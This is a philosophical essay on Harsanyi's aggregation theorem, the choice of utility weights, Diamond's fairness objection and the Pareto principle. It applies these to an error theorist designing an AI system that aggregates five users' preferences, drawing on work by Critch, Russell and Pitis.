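The constant b doesn't affect the ranking. The other numbers are the weights, and Pareto indifference allows them to be zero or negative. Even a social ordering that put the lowest total utility first would satisfy this condition, because it would rank two gambles equally whenever everyone was indifferent between them. To exclude such orderings, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) uses strong Pareto, which also requires the social ordering to rank gamble p above gamble q if at least one person prefers p and nobody prefers q. The weights can then all be chosen to be positive.

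None of these conditions mentions moral facts. Philosophers often restate the theorem as a claim about what is good for people and good overall, but Harsanyi stated it in terms of preferences, and an error theorist can use that version. Somebody or something still has to have the social preferences, and in the forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, it is an AI.

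### Why gambles lead to adding

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the idea with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. Each cares only about their own fruit. Compare two ways of using a coin:

- Together: on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, and on tails both get coconuts.
- Separately: on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, and on tails Bob gets a strawberry and Ann a coconut.

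Ann has an even chance of an apple in either gamble, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent between the gambles, so the social ordering must rank them as equal. If the outcome with two coconuts has a social utility of 0, the first gamble is worth half the social utility of pleasing both people. The second is worth half the social utility of pleasing only Ann plus half that of pleasing only Bob. Since the gambles are equal, the social utility of pleasing both must equal that of pleasing only Ann plus that of pleasing only Bob.

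The first gamble always leaves Ann and Bob equally lucky, and the second never does. A social ordering that meets Harsanyi's conditions can't depend on this difference.

This proof works only if we can give Ann what she wants without giving Bob what he wants. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's own proof relied on a similar assumption, which he didn't state until 1992. It fails in the five-person example, because everyone gets the same answer. But the theorem is true without it. A more general argument, close to one by d’Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, has three steps:

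1. If two gambles give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so they have the same social utility. Social utility therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities. For example, one gamble gives C with probability 10/17 and otherwise D, and another gives A with probability 27/85 and otherwise B. Each supporter of assisted dying gets an expected utility of about 0.32 from either gamble and each opponent gets about 0.68, so the two gambles must tie.
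2. Let a coin decide between any two gambles. Each person's utility for this arrangement is the average of their utilities for the two gambles, and the social utility is also an average. So whenever we average two lists of individual utilities, the social utility averages too, and the same is true for any other odds. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like this. Squaring doesn't, since the average of 0 and 1 is 0.5, whose square is 0.25, but the average of their squares is 0.5.
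3. Under strong Pareto, if one person's utility rises and nobody else's changes, social utility must rise. That person's weight is therefore positive.

### The weight that the theorem leaves open

In the five-person example, the theorem allows any positive *w*, the weight on each opponent relative to each supporter. As before, A wins if *w* is below 18/19 (about 0.95), B wins if it is above 12, and C wins in between. The whole ordering changes with *w* as follows:

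| *w* | Social ordering |
|---|---|
| Below 3/7 | A, C, D, B |
| 3/7 to 18/19 | A, C, B, D |
| 18/19 to 1.5 | C, A, B, D |
| 1.5 to 4 | C, B, A, D |
| 4 to 12 | C, B, D, A |
| Above 12 | B, C, D, A |

Of the 24 orderings without ties, 12 put C above D, as all five people want. The theorem allows only six of those 12, because it also requires the social ordering to respect unanimous preferences about gambles between the answers. For example, it rules out ranking D above both A and B, because the social ordering would then also have to rank D above a coin toss between A and B. Everyone prefers the toss, which gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, while D gives each supporter 0.2 and each opponent 0.3.

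Majority voting gives the first ordering in the table and the Borda count gives the third, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle which should win. It even allows a *w* of a million, which makes the two opponents joint dictators for nearly all practical purposes.

The theorem also doesn't always determine each person's individual weight. The three supporters have identical utilities, so only their combined weight matters. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 produce the same social ordering as 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1, or even 5, −1 and −1. Using a single *w* assumes that the designer treats people with the same preferences alike.

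Even if all the weights are 1, the social ordering may not treat people equally. If we multiply the opponents' utilities by 20 and divide their weights by 20, the social ordering stays the same. A weight is meaningful only once we have chosen a scale for each person's utility, for example by normalization.

Sen thought this was a serious defect, because he believed a proper derivation of utilitarianism would fix the weights independently of the utility functions they apply to. Mongin (1994) answered in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* with a version that uses the same weights across many profiles of utility functions. D'Aspremont and Mongin make the weights equal by adding anonymity, the condition that swapping utilities between people makes no difference.

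These versions answer Sen's complaint, but they don't help a designer who has only the five people's choices between gambles. Those choices don't fix anyone's unit of utility, yet under both versions a change of unit can change the social ordering. Both versions require utility numbers whose sizes can already be compared across people, and the designer would have to supply a basis for that comparison before equal weights were of any use.

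Harsanyi thought that anyone who followed his conditions would act as if they were comparing people's utilities, even without the facts to do so. He compared this to the theory of decisions under uncertainty, in which a rational person acts as if they assigned a probability to every hypothesis. If a designer ranks A and B as equal, then *w* is 1.5, whether or not the designer believes the opponents feel anything one and a half times as strongly as the supporters.

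According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, John Broome held that the theorem presupposes comparisons between people, while Richard Jeffrey held that we can derive such comparisons from a social ordering we judge to be fair. Jacob Nebel has argued more recently that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree. This seems right. A shopkeeper can put three metres of rope and two kilos of nails on one bill because each has a price, without believing that a metre equals some number of kilos. In the same way, a designer can choose a *w* without finding a fact for it to match.

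### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second condition, that the social ordering should satisfy expected utility theory. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and the social ordering ranks giving it to either one as equally good. Each patient's utility is 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. Giving it to the first patient outright produces a total of 1. Tossing a coin gives each patient an expected utility of 0.5, for the same total, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second patient a "fair shake".

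Changing the weights wouldn't help. Under expected utility theory, if two options rank equally, any gamble between them must rank equally with both.

In *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence*, Ma and Safra (2016) describe Harsanyi's reply. He doubted that lotteries made anything fairer. Even if they did, he thought another one would be unnecessary, because "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given each child an equal chance of being each person. Nobody observed that earlier lottery, so it is unlikely to console the patient who goes without.

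Ma and Safra show that accepting the reply has surprising consequences. They consider an observer who imagines having some chance of being each member of society. The observer must be a utilitarian if they treat lotteries over which person they will be as interchangeable with real lotteries and also meet three other conditions. One of those conditions is a mild form of Diamond's own concern for fairness, and none is the part of expected utility theory that he disputed. So someone who strictly prefers the coin toss and accepts the other conditions has to deny that the two kinds of lottery are interchangeable.

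Harsanyi also argued that a society should be at least as rational as its members. Ma and Safra reply that social decisions should follow social norms, such as fairness, and not principles taken from individual choice. An error theorist can't treat either claim as a moral truth, but a designer may have practical reasons on both sides. Users may accept an unwelcome result more readily if they had a chance of a better one. But a preference for tossing a coin can be hard to satisfy, because once the coin has landed in favour of the first patient, the choice is again between giving that patient the kidney and tossing a coin. A designer who preferred to toss the first time seems to have the same reason to toss again. They can stop by deciding that one toss was enough, but then their ranking depends on what has already happened as well as on what each patient can still get.

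We could instead count the toss as part of the outcome. Losing a fair toss is different from being passed over, and if the patients care about the difference, their utilities will reflect it. This works for a designer who cares about fairness only because the users do, but not for one who wants to toss a coin even though the users don't care. Under Pareto indifference, the social ordering can't depend on anything the users don't care about.

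### Without expected utility for the social ordering

If we drop the second condition, the first step of the proof still works, so the social ordering depends only on people's expected utilities. Under strong Pareto, it also favours raising one person's utility when nobody else's falls. But the second step fails, so social utility no longer has to be a weighted sum.

For example, the designer could use the Nash product, which multiplies the five people's expected utilities, with each person's utility set to zero at their least favourite answer. This rule satisfies Pareto indifference and never goes against a strict preference that everybody shares. C scores about 0.058. A gamble with a one-in-three chance of A and a two-in-three chance of C gives each supporter 0.6 and each opponent about 0.63, so it scores about 0.087. Under this rule the system would do best to answer by lottery, whereas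 a weighted sum never ranks a gamble above its best possible outcome.

This rule works without a shared unit, so it doesn't need *w*. The designer needs a weight for each person only if the social ordering has to satisfy expected utility theory. Without that requirement, the designer must instead choose a zero point for each person and accept a system that sometimes ranks a lottery above every definite answer.

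The designer could try to keep expected utility theory by multiplying people's utilities for each final answer and then averaging over the possible answers. But A and B each give somebody a utility of 0, so a coin toss between them would score 0. D would score about 0.0007, so the system would choose it even though all five people prefer the toss.

Someone who cares about how things turn out might defend choosing D by pointing out that the toss is certain to leave somebody with their least favourite answer. Unanimity is also less persuasive when people agree on a gamble only because they disagree about the odds. But if everyone agrees about the odds, a designer whose only aim is to serve the five people's preferences would struggle to justify giving them D.

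### Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

Harsanyi thought his theorem gave a new justification for utilitarianism, which tells us to maximize the sum of people's well-being. Sen objected that the theorem adds up VNM utilities, which need not measure well-being. These utilities come from choices between gambles, so they may reflect how people feel about risk as well as how much they would gain.

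The opponents of assisted dying, for example, would give up C only for a better than 95 per cent chance of B. They may think C is almost as good as B, or they may think it is only halfway between A and B but be very cautious. If we count C as 0.5 for each opponent and keep the other numbers, C's total falls from 3.1 to 2.2, and A wins with 3.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how this could turn the theorem into an argument for a different moral theory, prioritarianism, which holds that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Suppose each person's VNM utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people have a total well-being of 10 whether they have 5 units each or one has 10 and the other has none. But their VNM utilities add up to about 4.47 in the first case and 3.16 in the second, so adding VNM utilities would favour the equal outcome.

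The economist John Weymark developed Sen's criticism in 1991. Expected utility theory begins with a ranking of gambles, and many sets of numbers can represent the same ranking. If we cube everybody's VNM expected utilities, for example, the new numbers still rank every gamble correctly, but a weighted sum of them no longer gives the social ordering. Weymark concluded that the sum had no significance in itself, since it appears only because we chose VNM utilities. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepted that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that this criticism ignored, but he still found no compelling reason to treat VNM utilities as the right measure.

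Harsanyi never answered Sen directly. He wrote that if we would choose policies by adding up VNM utilities anyway, refusing to call them welfare is a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives Harsanyi a better reply to the charge that he confused VNM utility with well-being. We can tell which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but ordinary talk about boxes doesn't settle whether "twice as big" means twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume. Greaves suggests that "well-being" was similar before economists had VNM utility. People could say which of two lives was better for someone, but the word had no single exact meaning when they said how much better. If so, Harsanyi gave "well-being" a more exact meaning, and the theorem shows that under this meaning his conditions lead to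 a weighted form of utilitarianism.

Greaves considers other ways to measure well-being, such as counting the steps between levels of happiness or measuring how fast certain neurons fire. These depend on doubtful assumptions, and it isn't clear that they would track how much a change matters to someone, whereas VNM utility has at least some connection with that. Greaves presents this as a tentative conclusion about what the word meant. But if Greaves is right, part of the argument for utilitarianism rests on a decision about how to use a word. A utilitarian who believes there is a fact about how much better one life is than another won't be satisfied with such a decision.

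Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi without relying on such a decision. They imagine a classical utilitarian who already has a measure of well-being and ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. They assume that this person can extend the ranking to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. It follows that the measure of well-being is itself a VNM utility.

In the square-root example, our utilitarian ranks 5 units each as equal to 10 for one person and none for the other, whoever gets the 10. If their ranking of gambles met Harsanyi's conditions, it would come from a weighted sum of the square roots, and the two people's weights would have to be equal because the utilitarian treats them alike. But with equal weights, 5 units each ranks higher, which contradicts the original ranking. So either VNM utility isn't the square root of well-being, or the utilitarian has to break one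 of the conditions.

A utilitarian might override a preference that everybody shares. Suppose everyone can have either 5 units of well-being for certain or an even chance of 12 or nothing. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, everybody prefers the certain 5. But the gamble gives each person an expected well-being of 6, so someone who wanted to maximize expected well-being would choose it against everybody's wishes. Fleurbaey and Mongin don't know of any utilitarian who would reject their assumption, but one who thinks people are too cautious for their own good might. Greaves objects instead that Fleurbaey and Mongin assume well-being already has an exact measure, when that is what the dispute is about.

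An error theorist doesn't need the result to be utilitarian. Someone who wants the system to serve people's preferences can count the opponents' caution as part of what they want, since a cautious person does prefer C to a 94 per cent chance of B. The objection matters more to a designer who wants to count only how much people like each answer, not their attitude to risk. That designer would need evidence other than choices between gambles, and Harsanyi's theorem would not justify adding up the resulting numbers.

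## Whose ranking is Harsanyi's social ordering?

Harsanyi's theorem puts conditions on a social ordering without settling what that ordering is. There are at least five possibilities:

- It ranks gambles by how good they are overall.
- It records one person's preferences when that person takes an impartial attitude.
- It records the preferences of society as a whole.
- It records the goals that a designer gives to an AI system.
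- It describes any procedure that happens to meet Harsanyi's conditions.

The mathematics is the same on all five readings, but an error theorist can't accept all of them. The reasons for wanting the ordering to satisfy expected utility theory and to respect unanimity also differ between readings.

### Overall betterness

Broome takes each individual ordering to rank options by how good they are for that person, and the social ordering to rank them by how good they are overall. Greaves asks whether Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism, which is a theory about what is good, and so interprets the orderings the same way.

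An error theorist might accept that one outcome is better for Ann than another, if this means only that it satisfies her desires better. But if no outcome is better than another overall, there is no overall ranking for the theorem to describe.

Even someone who believes in such a ranking has to argue that it meets the conditions. Diamond's kidney case is a reason to doubt that it satisfies expected utility theory, and Greaves points out that valuing equality is a reason to doubt that it respects unanimity. Suppose two people can have 5 units of well-being each, or can toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. Each person's expected well-being from the toss is 5.5, so beforehand the toss is better for both. But it is certain to leave them unequal, so someone who thinks equality is good in itself may rank it lower.

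### One person's impartial preferences

Harsanyi instead took the social ordering to be one person's "ethical" preferences, the ones they have when they set their own position aside. Mongin (2001) explains in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* that Harsanyi distinguished these from the person's "subjective" preferences. One of the three supporters of assisted dying might want A but prefer C when thinking impartially about all five people. The social ordering is then that supporter's ethical ranking, and other people have their own. Molavi Vasséi, in *Bayesian Rationality, Equiprobability, and Rule Utilitarianism as a Cooperative Game*, accordingly describes the theorem as giving a set of formulas for ranking outcomes, one for each moral agent.

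An error theorist can accept this reading, because someone can take an impartial attitude without believing it is the correct one. Harsanyi may have been comfortable with that. He titled a 1958 paper "Ethics in terms of hypothetical imperatives", and a hypothetical imperative applies to you only if you have a certain aim.

Harsanyi held that ethical preferences must satisfy expected utility theory "if they are rational", in a passage quoted in the forum post *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*. An error theorist may doubt that rationality forbids preferring Diamond's coin toss. In that case the theorem applies only to people whose ethical preferences happen to have this structure, or who want them to. For example, the blog post *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* seeks an ethics based on other people's needs and wants, and adopts expected utility theory for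 the sake of consistency. It leans towards keeping that assumption over the Pareto condition, even though the Pareto condition looks more innocent.

As with Arrow's theorem, the case for unanimity is that someone guided only by what other people want has no obvious motive to overrule them when they agree. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say that unanimity expresses ethical individualism. It gives no weight to what Harsanyi called "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". Someone who wanted to preserve a language that nobody cared to speak would reject unanimity, and an error theorist couldn't call that a moral mistake.

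The weights also belong to the person whose preferences these are. Two people could care about all five users and meet Harsanyi's conditions, yet one could set *w* at 0.9 and rank A first while the other sets it at 1.1 and ranks C first. Harsanyi had a second argument that would remove this freedom.

### The impartial observer

Someone choosing between societies, with an equal chance of being anyone in the one they choose, faces a gamble. If they follow expected utility theory, they will pick the society with the highest average utility. The economist William Vickrey published a version of this argument in 1945, and Harsanyi came up with it independently in 1953. Vickrey's observer is like an immigrant who doesn't know what income they will have in a new country but keeps their own tastes. Harsanyi's observer also takes on the tastes of the person they become, a requirement that Heath (1988)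 compares to the Golden Rule.

In the five-person example, the observer has a three-in-five chance of being a supporter and a two-in-five chance of being an opponent. With the original numbers, C is worth 0.62 and A is worth 0.6, so the observer chooses C. But those numbers score everyone's best answer 1 and worst answer 0, and the observer may care more about getting their favourite answer if they turn out to be a supporter than if they turn out to be an opponent.

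An extended preference is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, shows that the observer needs more than each person's own choices between gambles, because those choices don't fix anyone's unit of utility. Hammond solves this by letting the observer also choose how likely they are to become each person.

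For example, we could offer the observer two improvements. One moves 8 percentage points of probability from being a supporter who gets B to being a supporter who gets A. The other moves 10 points from being an opponent who gets A to being an opponent who gets B. If the observer finds the improvements equally attractive, *w* is 0.8, and A wins.

Would every observer give the same answers? Mongin finds that Harsanyi's argument needs three assumptions besides expected utility theory:

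- The observer has an equal chance of being each person.
- When comparing two situations for the same person, the observer follows that person's preferences.
- All observers have the same extended preferences.

Harsanyi defended the third by arguing that the same psychological laws determine how much satisfaction anyone with given tastes gets from a given situation, so observers who knew those laws would agree. Mongin replies that they would agree only in their predictions. He adapts a fable by La Fontaine in which a banker is rich and worried and a shoemaker is poor and lighthearted. Each might understand both lives perfectly and still prefer the other's, so they would rank the two lives in opposite orders.

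Mongin shows that without the third assumption, each observer ends up with their own utilitarian formula. All the observers respect both the supporters' and the opponents' rankings of the four answers, but they can scale the two groups' utilities differently. An observer with a *w* of 0.8 picks A, and one with a *w* of 1 picks C.

Mongin also questions the equal chance. If being impartial means not knowing who you will be, ignorance alone doesn't make the chances equal. If it means treating people equally, the argument assumes the equal weights it was supposed to justify. An observer might think they were as likely to be an opponent as a supporter. Each opponent then has a probability of a quarter and each supporter a sixth, so with the original utilities *w* is 1.5. Mongin proves that, under suitable conditions, an observer's preferences reveal a unique set of these probabilities. They fix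 that observer's weights, which are usually unequal and may differ from another observer's.

Observers could agree to go by predicted satisfaction and ignore which life they would rather have. Mongin accepts that this might give them all the same formula. But they would first need a measure of satisfaction that allowed comparisons between people, which the argument from preferences was supposed to make unnecessary.

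In 1968 the economist Prasanta Pattanaik suggested getting a single ranking for society by applying Harsanyi's first theorem again, to the observers' ethical preferences. Mongin doubts that unanimity should settle moral disagreements so directly, and notes that the theorem fails when the observers assign different probabilities. Even where the theorem holds, somebody would have to choose a weight for each observer.

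### The preferences of society

Buchanan denied that society itself wants things, although the phrase "social preferences" suggests that it does. According to Essential Scholars (2023), he held that a collection of individuals has no preferences of the kind a person has, makes no choices, and experiences no gains or pains. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017) quotes his 1954 statement that voting and the market rest on a philosophy that "presumes no social utility".

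Error theory doesn't rule out this reading, since whether a society has preferences isn't a moral question. But it is difficult to find social preferences that meet Harsanyi's conditions. A group can have a settled way of making decisions, and we might call the results its preferences. However, the three-person cycle shows that majority voting can give results that aren't transitive, let alone consistent with expected utility theory. If society isn't a single agent, it is hard to see why its decisions should have the structure of one agent's preferences.

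Reading the social ordering as the preferences of a society with a mind of its own fits Harsanyi's theorem badly. Such a society might want glory or a larger territory when none of its members did, which would weaken the case for unanimity. Harsanyi's Pareto condition excludes those separate interests.

Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that Buchanan's criticism of Arrow is faulty. Even if it is, Buchanan could still be right that societies don't have preferences. But his objection doesn't apply to the other readings, because none of them treats society as having preferences.

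### The goals of an AI system

The social ordering can also be read as a ranking that a designer gives an AI system to act on. Whether the system follows that ranking is an ordinary fact about the system, so an error theorist can accept this reading as easily as Harsanyi's own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that several writers on AI alignment use the theorem this way, as a reason to have a system maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities.

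The designer's reasons for the two conditions are practical. A system with circular preferences might undo its own work. Reinforcement learning usually trains a system to maximize its expected total reward, which makes the second condition convenient. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that the standard version of reinforcement learning assumes even more than expected utility theory requires. However, a designer who wanted the system to toss Diamond's coin would have a reason to build it differently.

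The argument for unanimity comes from bargaining. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines two countries deciding whether to share a powerful AI system. If both would prefer the system to follow a different policy, sharing becomes less attractive than building rival systems. Critch therefore looks for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another.

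This doesn't settle the weights. As Critch says, a policy that serves the first country and ignores the second is Pareto optimal, but the second would hardly agree to it. The weights have to come from the designer or from a bargain, and a bargain depends partly on what each side could get without one. Two designers serving the same five people could give their systems different values of *w* without either system being faulty.

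### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give an example in which people's probabilities differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

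If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. But a robot with fixed weights can't follow that policy. After seeing the cake, whatever its colour, such a robot gives it all to Alice if her share of the weight is above two-thirds, all to Bob if it is below one-third, and half to each in between.

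To get the better policy, the robot has to weigh each person's utility by the probability that person gave to what it has seen. With equal starting weights, these are its options when the cake is red:

- All to Alice: 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27
- Half each: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20
- All to Bob: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 3

Critch and Russell prove that under every Pareto-optimal policy, the system uses each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person and, as it makes observations, gives more weight to whoever predicted them better. This change in weights in effect settles a bet between people with different beliefs. If everyone has the same beliefs, the relative weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

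In the five-person example, suppose the supporters put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60 per cent and the opponents put it at 50 per cent. If *w* starts at 1 and the system will answer tomorrow, rain lowers *w* to 0.83 and A wins, while a dry day raises it to 1.25 and C wins.

The formula for the changing weights is the same as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. The robot behaves as if it were unsure which of two packages was true. In Alice's package, she is right about the world and her utility is the correct one to maximize. In Bob's, he is right and the correct utility is his. A red cake is then evidence for Alice's package. Critch calls this interpretation "moral realism with Bayesian updating", but says that the variable standing for the correct package is "merely a fiction". He suggests that people who decide this way may feel they are discovering answers to moral questions. An error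 theorist can use the formula and treat the moral fact as just a device for calculating the weights.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the idea on a simulated frozen lake with two goals. The first person wanted the system to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeeded. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed a fifth of its moves would slip. On a lake with no slipping, the system first headed for goal 2, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned towards goal 1. The second person had given those eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the first person's relative weight had grown about sixfold. On a slippery lake, the first move slipped, which the first person had thought impossible, so their weight fell to zero.

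Both people would accept such a policy beforehand, but the loser may later want to back out. Desai and colleagues simulated the reward the loser would expect at each step. On the lake with no slipping, the second person's expected reward dropped sharply once the system turned away from goal 2.

Pitis also objects that settling bets is wasteful when the system has more information than the people it serves. If the robot's information already shows that the cake is red, giving it all to Alice produces a total utility of 30, while splitting it would produce 40. Pitis suggests trying to bring everyone's probabilities together instead. Greaves cites a similar argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont, that people have authority over their own tastes but not over the facts. This may persuade a designer who wants to give people what they want, but one who needs them to sign an agreement beforehand has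 more reason to respect their existing beliefs.

Pitis also shows that fixed weights can fail when people agree about the facts but differ in how much they discount the future. Suppose a day of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day of delay, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth. These are the total values of four plans:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
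| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the system adds up the values afresh each day, it will put off work every time and always play, which is the worst of the four plans. To keep to its original plan, it has to keep track of how much each objective has already been discounted. After one day, that means multiplying the value of play by 0.5 and the value of work by 0.9. Pitis's solution needs only one extra parameter for each objective. The same problem could arise for a household robot if Alice were less patient than Bob.

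Some later work avoids weighted sums. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts approval voting, the Borda count and other voting methods to choosing a policy for an AI system. There are too many possible policies to list in order, so the paper measures the volume of the set of policies that a person ranks below a given one.

### Any procedure that meets the conditions

On the last reading, the social ordering needn't be anybody's preferences or goals. A committee might reach its decisions by haggling, without thinking about weights. If its choices between gambles still satisfy expected utility theory and respect unanimity, we can describe them as maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Similarly, Critch and Russell prove that if a system can choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' expected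 utilities, even if nobody chose the weights.

An error theorist can accept this reading because it is only a description. But for the same reason, it doesn't explain why a procedure should meet the conditions. The theorem just doesn't apply to a procedure that breaks them, such as one that tosses Diamond's coin.

The weights in such a description still depend on how we scale people's utilities. But once we fix a scale, the description can be useful to the people a system serves. Suppose the company tells all five users that they count equally, on a scale where each person's best answer is 1 and worst is 0. An auditor could offer the system choices between gambles, work out that its *w* is 0.8, and tell the two opponents that each of them counts four-fifths as much as a supporter.

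## Is unanimity the only principle left?

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the choice of *w* to the designer. A cautious designer might therefore keep only the Pareto principle, which everyone seems able to accept. The designer would then rank C above D if all five people prefer C to D, and would leave options unranked where people disagree. Many economists have taken roughly this position, and it seems natural for an error theorist.

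### Versions of the principle

Arrow's theorem used weak Pareto, which applies only when everybody strictly prefers one option. Harsanyi's theorem used Pareto indifference. Strong Pareto includes Pareto indifference and adds that one option ranks above another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. So if a sixth user is indifferent between C and D, weak Pareto no longer applies to that pair, but strong Pareto still ranks C above D.

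Strong Pareto needs careful wording when people can't compare some of the options. It usually ranks one option above another if the first is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Hedden points out in *Parity and Pareto* that many well-known writers have replaced "at least as good" with "not worse", and that this version produces cycles. Suppose person 1 prefers X to Y, person 2 prefers Y to Z, and person 3 prefers Z to X, and none of them can compare any other pair. In each pair, one option is better for somebody and worse for nobody, so the "not worse" version ranks X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. The usual version leaves all three unranked.

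We can also apply the principle before or after uncertainty is resolved. Ex ante Pareto covers people's preferences between gambles or policies whose results they don't yet know. Ex post Pareto covers only their preferences between final outcomes. Harsanyi's theorem uses the ex ante version.

### The case for unanimity

Robbins's attack on comparing different people's satisfactions did not undermine the Pareto principle. As an essay on Econlib explains, unanimity requires neither a measure of anyone's happiness nor a comparison between people. *10 remarks on the foundations of welfare economics* (2021) traces economists' refusal to make such comparisons to "a quite radical moral scepticism". If that is right, unanimity became popular partly because it seemed to be the principle a moral sceptic could still accept.

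Also, if the system gives C instead of D, none of the five can complain that it served someone else at their expense.

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that a parliament should vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass it only if nearly everybody agreed. If a project is worth more than it costs, there should be some way of sharing the cost that leaves everyone better off. Buchanan built on this in 1959, arguing that an economist who recommends a policy is offering the hypothesis that everyone affected would agree to it, and that the way to test that hypothesis is to see whether they do.

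Unlike the Pareto principle, Wicksell's test needs a starting point. If the system now gives A, the three supporters of assisted dying will veto any change. If it gives B, the two opponents will. If it declines to discuss the matter, all five will agree to switch to C. So the result depends on where the system happened to start, which nobody had to agree to.

Buchanan and Gordon Tullock partly solved this by seeking agreement on general rules instead of particular decisions. People who don't know which side they will be on in future disputes might all accept majority voting. This could work for a system that will face thousands of questions. But the economist Pierre Lemieux, defending Buchanan's approach in a 2022 Econlib post, appeals to rules to which people "can be presumed to unanimously consent". If we only presume that people consent, somebody may still object when asked.

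### Is the Pareto principle a value judgment?

In the comments on Lemieux's post, the economist Scott Sumner replied that it was "just your opinion" that consent is a better criterion than maximizing utility. Another commenter had argued that consent is special because we can test it, and that everyone would "trivially" agree to use it as the standard. Sumner's comments suggest that not everyone would agree.

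Economists have argued for decades about whether Paretian economics must contain value judgments. George Archibald in 1959 and Pieter Hennipman from 1976 held that it needn't. They thought economists could use it to work out whether a change would give some people more of what they want and nobody less, without saying whether anyone should make the change. Ezra Mishan and Mark Blaug disagreed. According to Crooked Timber's *Economics as a moral science* (2013), philosophers of economics use the Pareto criterion as the textbook example of a value that economists don't sufficiently acknowledge. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* describes people who treat it as a moral mandate "somehow grounded in the science of economics".

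Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different claims. The statement "All five prefer C to D" describes five people, and it doesn't imply the recommendation "The system ought to give C rather than D." An error theorist can accept the description but has to reject the recommendation if "ought" is meant morally.

Archibald and Hennipman's reading therefore protects the Pareto principle from error theory, but it protects every other rule just as well. "C has the highest Borda score" and "A beats C by three votes to two" are also reports. If we want a rule with moral authority instead, error theory rules out unanimity and majority voting alike.

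Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that unanimity has less authority than it seems to, even if there are moral facts. He thinks its appeal comes from two other principles, neither of which is about preferences. One is that a people may govern itself. This concerns what people decide, and voters can all back a candidate for tactical reasons even though none of them likes that candidate best. The other is that we should make everyone better off when we can. This concerns well-being, and a smoker may prefer to go on smoking even though stopping would be better for them. Mongin says that preferences alone give an observer no reason to rank one option above another.

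That is a serious objection for someone who wants to know what is good for society. But the designer in our problem already wants to satisfy people's preferences, so has a reason to choose C when all five prefer it.

### Do anonymity and neutrality have an equal claim?

Like unanimity, anonymity (treating people alike) and neutrality (treating options alike) don't require comparing people's utilities. *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2006) states both conditions using only people's rankings. If there are no moral facts, none of the three principles is morally required.

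Still, more aims support unanimity than support anonymity or neutrality. A parent who loves one child more than the other has a reason to reject anonymity, but if both children prefer the beach to the museum, that parent has the same reason as any other to go to the beach. Anyone who gives some weight to each person's preferences has a reason to follow unanimous ones, even if the weights are unequal. Anonymity requires a further aim, such as having no favourites. Neutrality does too, since a designer who thinks declining to answer (D) is the safe default will want to treat it differently from the other options.

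Unanimity is therefore the principle that designers with different favourites can share. But it isn't enough on its own, because a rule that lets one of the five dictate every answer satisfies weak Pareto. A designer who dislikes dictatorship has to add anonymity or something like it.

Combining the principles adds little to unanimity. *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (Weymark 1984) keeps unrestricted domain, IIA and transitivity, adds anonymity and strong Pareto, and allows the social ordering to leave some options unranked. The only rule that meets these conditions ranks two options only when nobody disagrees about them.

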